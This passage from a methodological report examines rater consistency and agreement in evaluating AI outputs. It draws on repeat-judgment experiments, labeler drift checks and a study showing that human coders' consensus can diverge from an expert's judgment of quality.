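| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people agreed with themselves about as often as two of OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other. So in principle, inconsistency alone could produce the usual rates of agreement, even if everyone had the same taste. If two people have the same probability of choosing each answer, and every choice is independent, they agree with each other as often as each agrees with themselves.

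The same reasoning sets a minimum for how consistent trained raters are with themselves. On average, people can't agree with equally consistent colleagues more often than with themselves. If WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, they would probably have repeated their own judgments at least that often under the same tie rule, which would make them somewhat more consistent than the returning participants.

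The 68 percent has a standard error of at least 5 points, and 75 judgments from ten people are not fully independent. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. The participants had no training, and calling a tie the second time counted as a change. But the researchers had used a model to select pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choice easier, and some participants may have remembered their choices from three days before.

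Raters may be more consistent on narrower questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score changed by more than one point. Similarity is easier to judge than quality because raters don't have to decide which response is better. The sample is too small to show that ratings of form and meaning were more consistent than ratings of overall similarity.

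To check whether labelers gradually changed their criteria, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI included in most batches comparisons between the same baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. How often labelers preferred each stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's criteria were stable. Individual labelers could still have changed their minds from day to day in ways that cancelled out.

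Collecting votes from several raters works better against inconsistency than against other causes of disagreement, because two raters rarely make the same slip. Training can also reduce inconsistency if it gives raters a fixed procedure. But researchers can't tell how many votes they need unless they know how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. For this reason, Borgohain and Mariathas call repeat grading by physicians the highest priority for future work. It takes only one extra judgment per repeated item.

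A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people annotated 50 research papers twice, and so did an AI model. The model was more consistent than the people, but the authors warn that it may have repeated the same bias both times.

### Consensus and correctness

Groups of raters can also share a bias. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, using 2,560 messages that teachers had written to an AI platform for schools. The messages are not AI writing, but the same problem arises when trained raters set the standard for an automated judge.

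Three people labeled the messages with a list of 72 codes, such as "Grading" or "Unit Planning". A message could have several codes or none. Before starting, the coders did three practice rounds, discussed borderline cases and wrote a common protocol. Five AI models then applied the same codes.

The researchers measured agreement with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two coders both applied divided by the number that either applied. If each coder applies two codes and they share one, the similarity is one third. The three human coders averaged 0.52 with each other, and the models averaged 0.30 with the human coders, so the models did worse by the usual standard.

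A former schoolteacher with a doctorate in education then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a preference, the expert chose the person's codes 265 times and the model's 250 times. By this expert's judgment, the models' disagreement with people did not mean they coded worse overall, although two models lost to people significantly more often than they won.

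For some codes, the expert mostly sided against the people. The table shows how often the expert preferred the set with a given code when the other set lacked it.

| Code | Similarity between coders | Only the person applied it | Only the model applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language arts skills | 0.48 | 30% | 61% |
| Entire lesson planning | 0.50 | 32% | 56% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support adjusted to pupils' levels) | – | 86% | 27% |

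Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that the coders shared too narrow a reading of codes like the first two, and that their agreement hid the problem. This is plausible, since the coders had built their protocol together. If following it led them to apply a code too sparingly, they would all have left it out of the same messages. The result for tiered scaffolding shows that the expert did not simply favor the models.

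However, the evidence that a human consensus was wrong is indirect. The expert compared one person's codes with one model's and was never asked to judge just the codes that all three people agreed on. The coders also disagreed a lot, with a similarity of 0.48. The expert chose between whole sets of codes, so a preference could have depended on another code in the set. The median code had only 18 disputed comparisons.

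The main limitation is that there was only one expert. The authors acknowledge that another expert might have agreed with the coders' reading, and they claim only that agreement and quality can diverge. A panel would be a stronger check, but its members would probably disagree too. When two of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts reviewed the same section of an answer, they reached different verdicts about one time in five.
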